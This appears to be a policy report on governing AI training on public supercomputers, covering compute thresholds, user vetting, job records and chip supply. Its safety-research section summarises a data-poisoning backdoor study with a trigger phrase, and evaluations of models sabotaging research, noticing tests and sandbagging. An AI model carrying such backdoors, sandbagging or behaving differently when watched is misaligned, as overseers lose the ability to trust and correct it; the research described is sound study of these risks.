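The smallest purchase on Lux and the largest award in the British open call happen to be the same size, 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 5.04 billion GPU-seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, they allow very different amounts of training:

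- Lux at FP8: 5.04 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP
- Isambard-AI at 16 bits: 5.04 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The second line uses the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Isambard-AI's chips contain the same GPU. FP8 doubles the speed on each machine if the project uses it, so the fivefold difference comes from this doubling and a chip about 2.5 times as fast.

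| Utilisation | Lux, FP8 | Lux, 16-bit | Isambard-AI, FP8 | Isambard-AI, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

The main European threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The British project stays below it in every case, but the Lux buyer is very close to it, with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 39 per cent utilisation and 1.01 × 10^25 at 40 per cent. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure and expects developers to write down their assumptions. It counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. A given training run therefore has the same total at FP8 as at 16 bits, but finishes sooner at FP8. In a fixed number of hours, FP8 allows up to twice as much training.

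Counting downtime as computing time can cause a larger error than misjudging utilisation. The Swiss team estimated that repeating its larger Apertus run would occupy 8.8 million GPU-hours, including interruptions. If an official multiplied all those hours by the normal running speed of 325 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the result would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. The run took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Using only the 6 million productive hours gives 7.0 × 10^24, which is 4 per cent too high. The Commission also accepts an estimate of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a centre that knows both numbers can use it to check the estimate based on GPU-hours.

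### Where the legal thresholds lie

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines give 10^23 FLOP as a rough test for the lower level, if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This figure is not in the Act and does not bind the courts. For the higher level, the Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU market (European Commission, *Article 51*, text in force on 27 July 2026).

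California, New York and Illinois apply a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Californian law, included in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model above that figure. The table converts each threshold into GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Rule | Training FLOP | Isambard-AI, 16-bit | Lux, FP8 |
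|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (indicative) | 10^23 | 70,000 GPU-hours | 14,000 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 7.0 million | 1.4 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 70 million | 14 million |

Training a language model to the lower European threshold takes about 70,000 GPU-hours. That is only slightly above the British open call's minimum award, so most language models that use a full award would reach it. Reaching the higher European threshold of 10^25 operations would take nearly all of the call's 8 million hours. Reaching the threshold in the American state laws would take the whole of Isambard-AI about 18 months, or half of Lux a year. For now, a national centre will often have to deal with the rules at the lower European threshold but rarely with the state laws.

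Those lower rules mainly require a developer to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Above 10^25, even the developer of an open model must meet every requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

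Simulation groups need not worry much about these rules. The Commission lists a weather or physics model trained with 10^24 FLOP as outside the general-purpose category, because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. A chess program and a speech transcriber trained with the same amount of compute are also outside it.

The American laws combine the FLOP threshold with a revenue test. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, one whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million when its affiliates are included, must also publish a safety framework and assess the risk of catastrophes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois uses the same two tests. Large developers there will also need a yearly outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois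 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Who counts as the developer

None of these laws makes an organisation a developer merely because it owns the computer. The EU places the duties on the "provider", the body that develops a model or has it developed, and then releases it under its own name. A university that trains a model on a public supercomputer and releases it is normally the provider. But if a ministry commissions the model from the university and releases it under its own name, the ministry is the provider.

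It is less clear who counts as the provider in a joint project. The Commission usually considers it to be the consortium's coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, and officials have to judge each case. Any duties the Swiss centre CSCS had for Apertus would come from helping to develop the model, not from running the supercomputer. A university outside the EU is also covered if it supplies a model in the EU, and it must appoint a representative there unless the model qualifies for the open-licence exemption.

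Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on duties only if the extra training uses enough compute. The Commission's rough threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original. For the larger Apertus model, that would be 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at 16-bit precision. This is more than the largest British award of computing time, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

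California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, so the developer would again be the university rather than the computing centre. California does not exempt universities, and a large research university can easily have more than $500 million in revenue, so it could in principle face the same duties as a large company.

The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited universities and colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI Consortium, through which New York research institutions share an AI supercomputer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies this exemption as one of the main differences from California's law. A university in another state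 is not exempt if its model operates in New York.

The EU's research exemption depends on a model's purpose rather than the type of institution developing it. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawmakers wanted to protect the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

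This exemption can end long after the last job has finished. If a university uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to study how models learn and publishes only a paper, the model probably stays outside the Act. But if the university later uploads the weights to a public library for anyone to use, the Commission may regard this as placing the model on the market, even if it is free. The university could dispute this, because the Act requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity. A centre should ask about release plans when a team applies, and name the responsible developer in the terms of access.

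### The American rule for large clusters

In October 2023, the United States also began to require owners of large AI clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power, under President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The rule covered machines in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second (100 exaFLOP/s) and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

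The rule did not cover foreign machines, and several of the machines in the table did not yet exist. Applying the rule's speed test to them still shows how far public centres are from that scale.

| Machine | Dense FP8 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Above 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 11 | no |
| Lux | 20 | no |
| JUPITER | 48 | no |
| Equinox, planned | about 45 | only at the advertised speed |
| Large EU Gigafactory, phase 1 | 80 | no |
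| Large EU Gigafactory, phase 2 | 200 | yes |
| Solstice, planned | about 450 | yes |

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted at the time that the order did not specify a number format. Whether Equinox would meet the order's reporting threshold depends on the format used. It would reach 200 exaFLOP/s at Nvidia's advertised speed. Any new rule based on machine speed needs to specify the number format and exclude speed gains from sparsity.

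The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Reaching that lower threshold on Isambard-AI at 16 bits would again take about 70,000 GPU-hours. Engineering biology is one of the British call's six priority areas, and a project in that area could use up to 20 times as much. Under such a rule, public centres would have had to deal with reportable biology models long before coming near the general threshold.

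### Checks before the first job

A centre has its best chance to ask questions before it grants any hours. The plan for Isambard-AI that Williams and Alam, in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, presented in 2024 links every user to an approved project:

1. The funders approve a project and issue a grant number.
2. The centre checks the number and creates a project record with the lead researcher, dates, hours, description and users.
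3. The lead researcher invites each team member, who registers through their own institution's login system.
4. The lead researcher confirms that the person who registered is the one invited. Leads have a reason to be careful, because every user draws on their hours.
5. Each user logs in with a second proof of identity and receives a certificate that soon expires.

According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, the user's home institution sends the centre their name, institution and work email address. Staff at the institution have usually met the user, so this is better evidence of identity than an email address and a credit card. But Isambard-AI therefore relies on checks at many universities and companies. A five-person start-up has no large personnel office to vouch for its employees. A real employee can also work secretly for someone else, which no login system will detect.

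Export-control screening deals with a different risk, the transfer of sensitive technology. Staff compare users and their employers with government lists of restricted people and organisations. They also check whether the program, data or results need a licence before certain foreigners may see them. This matters most on a machine such as Lux, which accepts export-controlled work. Staff can clear every name and still miss a partner whom the project lead did not mention, so the centre has to repeat the screening when people join or leave.

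Project review is the main way to check what the compute will be used for. UKRI asks applicants to the open call about their organisation, team members and "trusted research", its term for managing the risks of international collaboration. The reviewers do not score those answers, so UKRI's staff have to follow up anything worrying.

For a large training run, a centre should also ask how many weights and tokens the team plans to use, where the data come from, who will be able to use the model and what tests it will undergo. The centre can use the first two answers to check the size of the request. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at 16 bits. If the team has asked for 1.4 million GPU-hours, it may be planning several runs or allowing for failures, but it should be able to explain the difference.

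Usage quotas like those in the British open call also limit what a thief can do with a stolen account if these checks fail. If a project with 1.4 million GPU-hours a year had equal monthly quotas, a thief could use at most 117,000 GPU-hours before the next month began, enough for about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Without a quota, the thief could use the full award in less than two weeks by running jobs on the whole machine.

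### What job records reveal

Once a project is running, the scheduler records every job. These records are reliable because the centre also uses them for its accounts, but they contain only some of the information an overseer would want.

| Question | Job record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the job? | user account and project | home institution's login |
| How large was it? | number of nodes, start and end times | – |
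| How much training did it do? | GPU-hours only | speed measurements, or weights and tokens |
| What was it for? | a job name that the user chose | proposal and final report |
| Which data did it use? | usually nothing | data plan, interviews with the team |
| What can the model do? | nothing | tests of the finished model |

A job that occupies 256 Isambard-AI nodes for 48 hours appears in the record as 49,000 GPU-hours, which is at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOP at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation. The record would look the same whether the team had trained a climate model, a chatbot or a model that designs proteins. Measurements of the GPU's matrix units can distinguish most AI training from traditional simulation, but not one kind of AI training from another.

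A centre could inspect users' files, but users can encrypt data or give programs misleading names. Even an honest team's training data may run to tens of terabytes, far more than staff could read. A model's capabilities are even harder to check, because its developers often do not know what it can do until they test it.

The legal total also differs from the total in a centre's records. For models near the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts most of the computing that improves the finished model, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the creation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discards. It excludes tests of the model, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate. The centre's records include GPU-hours for the failed experiments, but not the computing used to create synthetic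 data on a commercial cloud.

A model's training compute can also exceed the threshold even if no single centre supplies that much. OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European machines. If all the GPUs matched an H100 and trained one model at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or only 3.6 × 10^24 per centre if split equally. In practice, the project will train several models on a mixture of chips, and EuroHPC JU knows about all four awards because it granted them. A developer who combined awards from different countries would be much harder to notice.

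Records are most useful for finding where a project's activity doesn't match its approved plan. Warning signs include a materials project that suddenly runs 1,000-GPU jobs, a user who logs in from two continents on the same day, and a project that writes 140-gigabyte checkpoints when its proposed model would produce ones a tenth that size. Each may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of method or a conference trip. Staff should ask the lead researcher first and pause the account if they get no good answer.

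### Reporting incidents

A computing centre may be the first to learn that someone has stolen a password or copied a model's weights. Williams and Alam planned to send logs from all of Isambard's systems to a separate, off-site security centre, so that an intruder who took over the supercomputer could not easily erase them. The university would also have a "kill switch" to cut the network connection.

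The legal duty to report a serious AI incident falls on the developer. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours in ordinary cases. Both states define these incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

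Nearly all models on public machines are below the threshold in these laws, so a centre needs its own reporting rules. It could require users to report within a few days any stolen weights, dangerous test results or serious departures from the approved plan. For the few models above the threshold, staff could contact the authorities themselves, because California and New York both accept incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers.

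### Compared with checks on cloud customers

Several proposals would require cloud companies to make similar checks, modelled on the "know your customer" rules for banks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

National centres already know much more about their users than these proposals would require. A cloud company usually has a name, payment details and a record of the computing hours it sold. A national centre also has a proposal, a list of team members, outside reviews and a promise to report results. Users accept these requirements because the computing time is free. A paying customer may refuse to describe an unreleased product, particularly to a cloud company that develops competing AI models.

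But cloud checks could reach far larger projects. A centre may investigate a student's request for 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 10^22 FLOP, while a commercial cloud customer trains a model with 10,000 times as much. Cloud checks would still miss companies that train in their own data centres, such as SpaceXAI at Colossus 2, because no outside provider could report them. Governments would need to place duties on those developers directly, as the state laws do.

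A public laboratory runs Lux, and companies buy hours on half of it. That half would be a good place to test whether companies will answer questions about the size and purpose of their training runs, and whether their answers match the records.

### Is compute still a useful measure?

The main objection to FLOP thresholds is that better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. The strength of this objection depends on how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

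| Years from now | FLOP needed | GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 325,000 |

If the trend continued, the largest British award would be enough after a little over two years. A university team might need longer, because companies keep many of their best methods and data secret. The estimate is also an average, and the compute needed may fall much more slowly for some abilities than for others.

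Evidence from Anthropic supports the objection. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. By that count, those models fall outside the American definition of a frontier model, even though the laws are meant to cover the most advanced systems.

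The same thresholds can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections may be too high, because outside analysts have to rely on public estimates of compute, and Kaplan wrote that such estimates for Claude models have usually exceeded the real figures.

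Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not one. The American state laws give regulators no comparable way to add a model below the threshold.

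Another reply is that efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more compute. A company with 100 times as many GPUs can use the same better algorithms to train a stronger model, or run many more experiments to find the next improvement. Kaplan also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason to monitor an organisation's total computing power as well as its largest single run. Such monitoring does little to stop someone with a modest allocation from reaching a dangerous capability that larger runs reached a year earlier.

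Governments can also change the thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the year's priorities. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. A computing centre's records would help with that verification.

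However, whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Lawmakers should raise it as developers use more compute if they want to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, which is about 200,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at 16-bit precision. It would then cover many ordinary university projects.

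The amount of compute a project requests is a sensible guide to how closely a national centre should examine it, because a large job leaves less capacity for other users and has more potential to produce an advanced model. But it doesn't reliably indicate danger in fields such as biology, where a small specialised model may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. In those fields, the centre needs to ask about a project's subject and data regardless of how many hours it requests.

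### What the checks cost open science

Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects in its first year. Spending half a day reviewing the risks of each one would take a specialist 500 working days, which is more than two full-time jobs. Reviewers could instead look only at projects that receive at least 700,000 GPU-hours, which corresponds to 10^24 FLOP. Isambard-AI can supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, enough for at most 68 projects of that size, and reviewing them all would take 34 days. A short question about dangerous biology or cyberattacks on every application form could identify smaller projects that also need a specialist review.

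Delay matters more for small awards. EuroHPC JU promises companies a Fast Lane decision in four working days, and a two-week risk review would remove most of that advantage. Many applicants could pay for a commercial cloud instead and face fewer questions. If only public machines had strict checks, risky work might move to commercial clouds, where it is harder to detect, while the researchers who stayed would be slowed down.

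These checks would burden some groups more than others. Nationality checks can delay foreign doctoral students whose funding lasts only a few years. Detailed questions about methods increase the risk that a rival reviewer learns of an unpublished idea. Monitoring the contents of jobs would put patients' records and company data at risk. A centre can limit the harm by keeping sensitive answers away from peer reviewers, deleting detailed records after a fixed period and letting applicants appeal. It should also publish how many projects it delayed or refused, the reasons, and the average wait by type of applicant. Outsiders need this information to judge whether the system is careful or arbitrary.

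## What governments can do with their own machines, and where suppliers limit them

A government can regulate AI without owning a supercomputer. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a company's general-purpose model and fine the company, wherever the model runs. With a public machine, a government's researchers can also train models to study how they go wrong, and the government can support open models or attach conditions to the computing time it gives away. But most public machines depend on American chips, and many tests of the leading models require cooperation from the companies that own them.

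### Safety research on Isambard-AI

Britain paid for Isambard-AI partly to support safety research. The grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, list "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the machine's purposes. The main government body for this work is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

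The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI its own track on AIRR, so it does not have to compete in open calls, and lets it decide how to use its hours. AISI describes this as priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that figure covers the whole national programme, including a planned exascale machine. Neither the roadmap nor AISI's description specifies how many GPU-hours AISI will get.

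In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into normal training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, the phrase that triggers the fault and then gibberish.

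In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

An experiment like this requires control over the training data from the start, so nobody could do it with only a finished commercial model. But it does not require a huge machine:

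- One model with 13 billion weights: 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion tokens = 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP
- All 72 models: about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP
- Time on Isambard-AI at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation: about 180,000 GPU-hours

This is less than 0.4 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Souly and colleagues credit the machine but do not say which experiments they ran on it, so they may have trained the largest models elsewhere.

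Geodesic Research, a non-profit group that worked with AISI, used Isambard-AI to study whether stories about AI affect a model's behaviour. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), it trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data that included extra accounts of AI behaving well or badly. Adding accounts of good behaviour cut the share of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and much of this improvement remained after later training. Average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier and that they tested them only on simple questions with two possible answers.

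AISI can also pass computing time to outside groups. It gave Geodesic access to Isambard-AI for a later study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by an invented word. They then trained it on harmful advice with the marker present and tested it without the marker. A model with 120 billion weights gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a similar model that had skipped the first step.

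The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights from the same family, and a simpler existing technique did at least as well. This result shows why safety researchers need enough computing power to repeat experiments on models of several sizes. A team with only enough computing power to test the 120-billion-weight model might have thought the method was ready to use.

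Public machines often provide only part of what a project needs. In the study *Deep Ignorance* (2025), AISI and the research group EleutherAI filtered training data to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. They used Isambard to try to break those safeguards, but developed the filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and trained the models on another private provider's cluster.

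### Tests that need the developer's help

These experiments used small models trained from scratch or larger ones whose weights anyone can download. The most capable models are usually closed, meaning that the weights stay on the developer's systems, and adding more public GPUs does not change that.

AISI's tests for sabotage depend on access that developers control. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, where they had chances to undermine safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or by three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's. The test also relied on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to play the users and produce the results of the simulated tools.

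A model may behave better if it suspects a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident that nobody will notice. To investigate this, AISI needs realistic tests, and it also needs access to the model's reasoning, which only the developer can provide.

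Other tests need even deeper access. Some models may sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly on a test to hide an ability. In an experiment by the AI Security Institute, extra training was an effective way to remove sandbagging, but outside testers cannot always train a company's model. The institute also runs cyber tests with some safety filters switched off to find out what a model can do without them, according to its *Incident Report*.

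| Test | What AISI needs | Can it proceed without the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Train small models on altered data | GPUs and data | yes |
| Try to remove an open model's safeguards | GPUs and downloaded weights | yes |
| Question a released closed model | an ordinary account | yes, unless the company blocks it |
| Test a closed model before release | early access | no |
| Read a closed model's full reasoning | permission to see it | no |
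| Test without the company's safety filters | special access | no |
| Retrain a closed model to reveal hidden abilities | its weights or training system | no |

AISI has no legal power to fill these gaps. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) established it as a research body that relies on voluntary information sharing and has no responsibility for release decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Parliament never passed a law creating it. If a company refuses early access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A duty to publish refusals would give AISI more influence over the leading companies than another few thousand GPUs would.

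### Hours for open frontier models

The amended EuroHPC regulation provides for free access time for projects that build open frontier models, which are highly capable models whose weights anyone can download. But in a November 2025 draft of the amendment, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), governments described even the EU's most advanced AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models. They expected frontier models to need at least three to four times as many processors.

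The Gigafactories would be large enough, but the public will control only part of their time. In the earlier example of a large Gigafactory, public buyers had 24 million GPU-hours a year for building models. Suppose a project wants to train one model with 10^26 FLOP on accelerators like the H100, at 40 per cent utilisation:

- GPU-hours at 16 bits: 70 million, or 2.9 years of the public development hours
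- GPU-hours at FP8: 35 million, or 1.5 years
- Time on all 40,000 accelerators at FP8: 35 million ÷ 960,000 a day = 37 days

One large open model would therefore use up the public's development hours at a site for more than a year, even if the FP8 training went perfectly. The same 35 million GPU-hours could give 700 start-ups 50,000 each. The November draft also encouraged states to give EuroHPC JU any spare time on their AI Factories and Gigafactories, mainly for start-ups and small firms, so an open frontier project could not count on getting much of it.

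EuroHPC JU could combine computing hours from several sites, as it did for OpenEuroLLM. This works well if each site trains a different model or handles a different stage. Splitting one training run between cities is much harder, because the links between sites are slower than the network inside each site.

The rules for awarding this computing time should specify whether projects can publish only their models' weights or must also release their data and code, as Apertus did, so that outsiders can check how developers built the models. The rules should also require projects to test their models before release, since nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

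### Conditions attached to free hours

British conditions mainly concern where the work takes place and whether it is legal. AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* says that companies receiving computing hours through the state-backed fund undergo due diligence and must follow UK law, including copyright law. The government also considers responsible research when selecting larger projects, as in its December 2025 call on AI for science.

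European and American programmes put more weight on publication. Most users with free EuroHPC time must share what they learn under open-science rules. DOE charges nothing to researchers who intend to publish, but charges the full cost to companies that want to keep their results private. None of these conditions requires a developer to test a finished model for dangerous abilities or show it to AISI before release.

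That is a missed opportunity. The British government cannot make a frontier company hand over its weights, but it could ask a start-up to let AISI test its model in return for a million free GPU-hours. Few of these models would be dangerous today, but testing them would give AISI practice with full access, and the arrangement would already be in place if a subsidised company later built something more capable. Like other checks, the requirement should apply only to large awards or risky subjects, so that it does not drive start-ups to commercial clouds.

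UKRI can enforce conditions on the use of Isambard-AI. According to Williams and Alam, it has discretion over who uses the machine and for what, and every user must accept the university's access terms. It is unclear how often UKRI stops a project for breaking the rules. Its power is greatest before and during the work. Afterwards it can refuse the next application, but it cannot undo a release or remove copyrighted books from a trained model.

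The published figures for one project show why staff should check such claims. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes Pleiades 2, a medical model by the British company Prima Mente for studying Alzheimer's disease. It reports that the model has 100 billion weights and 80 trillion tokens of training data, and that the company received 1 million GPU-hours.

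- Training work by the rule of thumb: 6 × 100 billion × 80 trillion = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Work possible in 1 million GPU-hours at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation: 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The first figure is 34 times the second. One possible explanation is that Pleiades 2 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, as some designs do. The figures would match if it used about 3 billion. Alternatively, the company may have used other machines, or the published figures may describe a plan. A specialised medical model would probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI anyway. For a chatbot, however, the explanation would determine whether the model was far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or well below it.

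### Dependence on American chips

Much of the money for a public AI machine goes to one supplier. The director of Isambard-AI, Simon McIntosh-Smith, values each of its Nvidia chips at about £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the 5,448 chips are worth about £136 million, or about 60 per cent of the £225 million the government provided.

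Britain wants to avoid relying on a single company. In its roadmap, it promises a broad range of suppliers and reserves some AIRR capacity for new kinds of chip. The national AI machines have so far used processors from Intel, Nvidia and AMD. Using several suppliers helps with price and protects against one company's delays. It offers no protection against a change in US policy, because all three firms are American, as are Dell and HPE, the other two hardware partners listed in *AI Research Resource*.

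In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. It exempted Britain, France and Germany from the caps, but not Switzerland or Poland, which both have public AI computing programmes. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. A new export restriction could delay spare parts, expansion or the next purchase, though it would not switch off a machine that a centre already owns.

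The EU has tried to secure its supply through diplomacy. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports that, after the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm meant to give Gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware. But a letter of intent is usually not a binding order, and the three companies cannot guarantee that the US government will allow them to deliver.

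The consortia may buy from Europe or from "likeminded" countries, and may reserve some purchases for European start-ups. Their first phase requires at least 220,000 H100-equivalents across seven sites (25,000 at each of four sites and 40,000 at each of the other three). European chip firms are unlikely to supply more than a small part of that by 2028.

### Who may join a Gigafactory

EU law is stricter about who owns a Gigafactory than about who makes its chips. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a "majority ownership" rule for consortia and a ban on "high-risk vendors" in their supply chains. Organisations from countries outside EuroHPC face restrictions or exclusion if their participation would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. Officials judge this case by case, so an American cloud company may still join if they see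 no such harm.

The European AI Forum, an association that represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, wants a firmer rule. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asks EuroHPC JU to assess every consortium for dependence on large non-European cloud providers and to disqualify any consortium in which such a provider has a dominant or controlling position.

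The forum has a good argument about control, because Europe could remain dependent on a foreign operator even for a machine that its taxpayers helped to fund. But the forum's members have a commercial interest in keeping large rivals out. Excluding experienced cloud companies could leave fewer bidders able to finance and run a site that costs billions of euros. The proposal also would not reduce dependence on Nvidia or AMD, because a wholly European consortium would probably buy the same chips.

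### LineShine, the Chinese exception

China's LineShine supercomputer has no Nvidia or AMD accelerators. It is housed at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, and in June 2026 it became the first Chinese machine to lead the Top500 since 2017 (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

If it could train a model at the 7.92 exaFLOP/s it reached on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP, the timings would be:

- Larger Apertus model: 6.74 × 10^24 ÷ 7.92 × 10^18 = 851,000 seconds, or 10 days
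- Model with 10^26 FLOP: 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

Real training would be slower, and few AI programs are written for machines without accelerators. Still, export controls on GPUs do not prevent a state that can build a machine like this from doing mid-sized AI training runs.

LineShine is weaker evidence about China's ability to compete in frontier AI. A high Top500 rank does not show what a machine is used for, and building one fast computer without accelerators does not show that a country can make AI chips in the hundreds of thousands. LineShine was also the only large new Chinese system on the list, and the list leaves out most AI machines.

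### Does public compute give governments leverage?

Supporters of public machines argue that they give governments independence and expertise. McIntosh-Smith says that overseas access to major commercial models has sometimes ended without warning, which is dangerous for a government that relies on them. A state with its own machine can keep running any open model it has already downloaded, and the University of Bristol is preparing a service to do this. The university has also built a team of about 35 people in two years. Officials who work with such experts are harder to mislead about what a model costs to train or whether a safety test is practical.

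Some of the research has reached the companies. Anthropic helped to write the poisoning study, and the University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's training data in its own experiments. Neither company had to do this, but public researchers gained some influence, though not control, by producing something useful.

Sceptics reply that a government can bargain with computing time only if the recipient needs it. Start-ups and universities do, as the long queues for Isambard-AI show, but frontier developers do not. Britain plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, to about 110,000 H100-equivalents at dense speed, which would be about 7 per cent of the current capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

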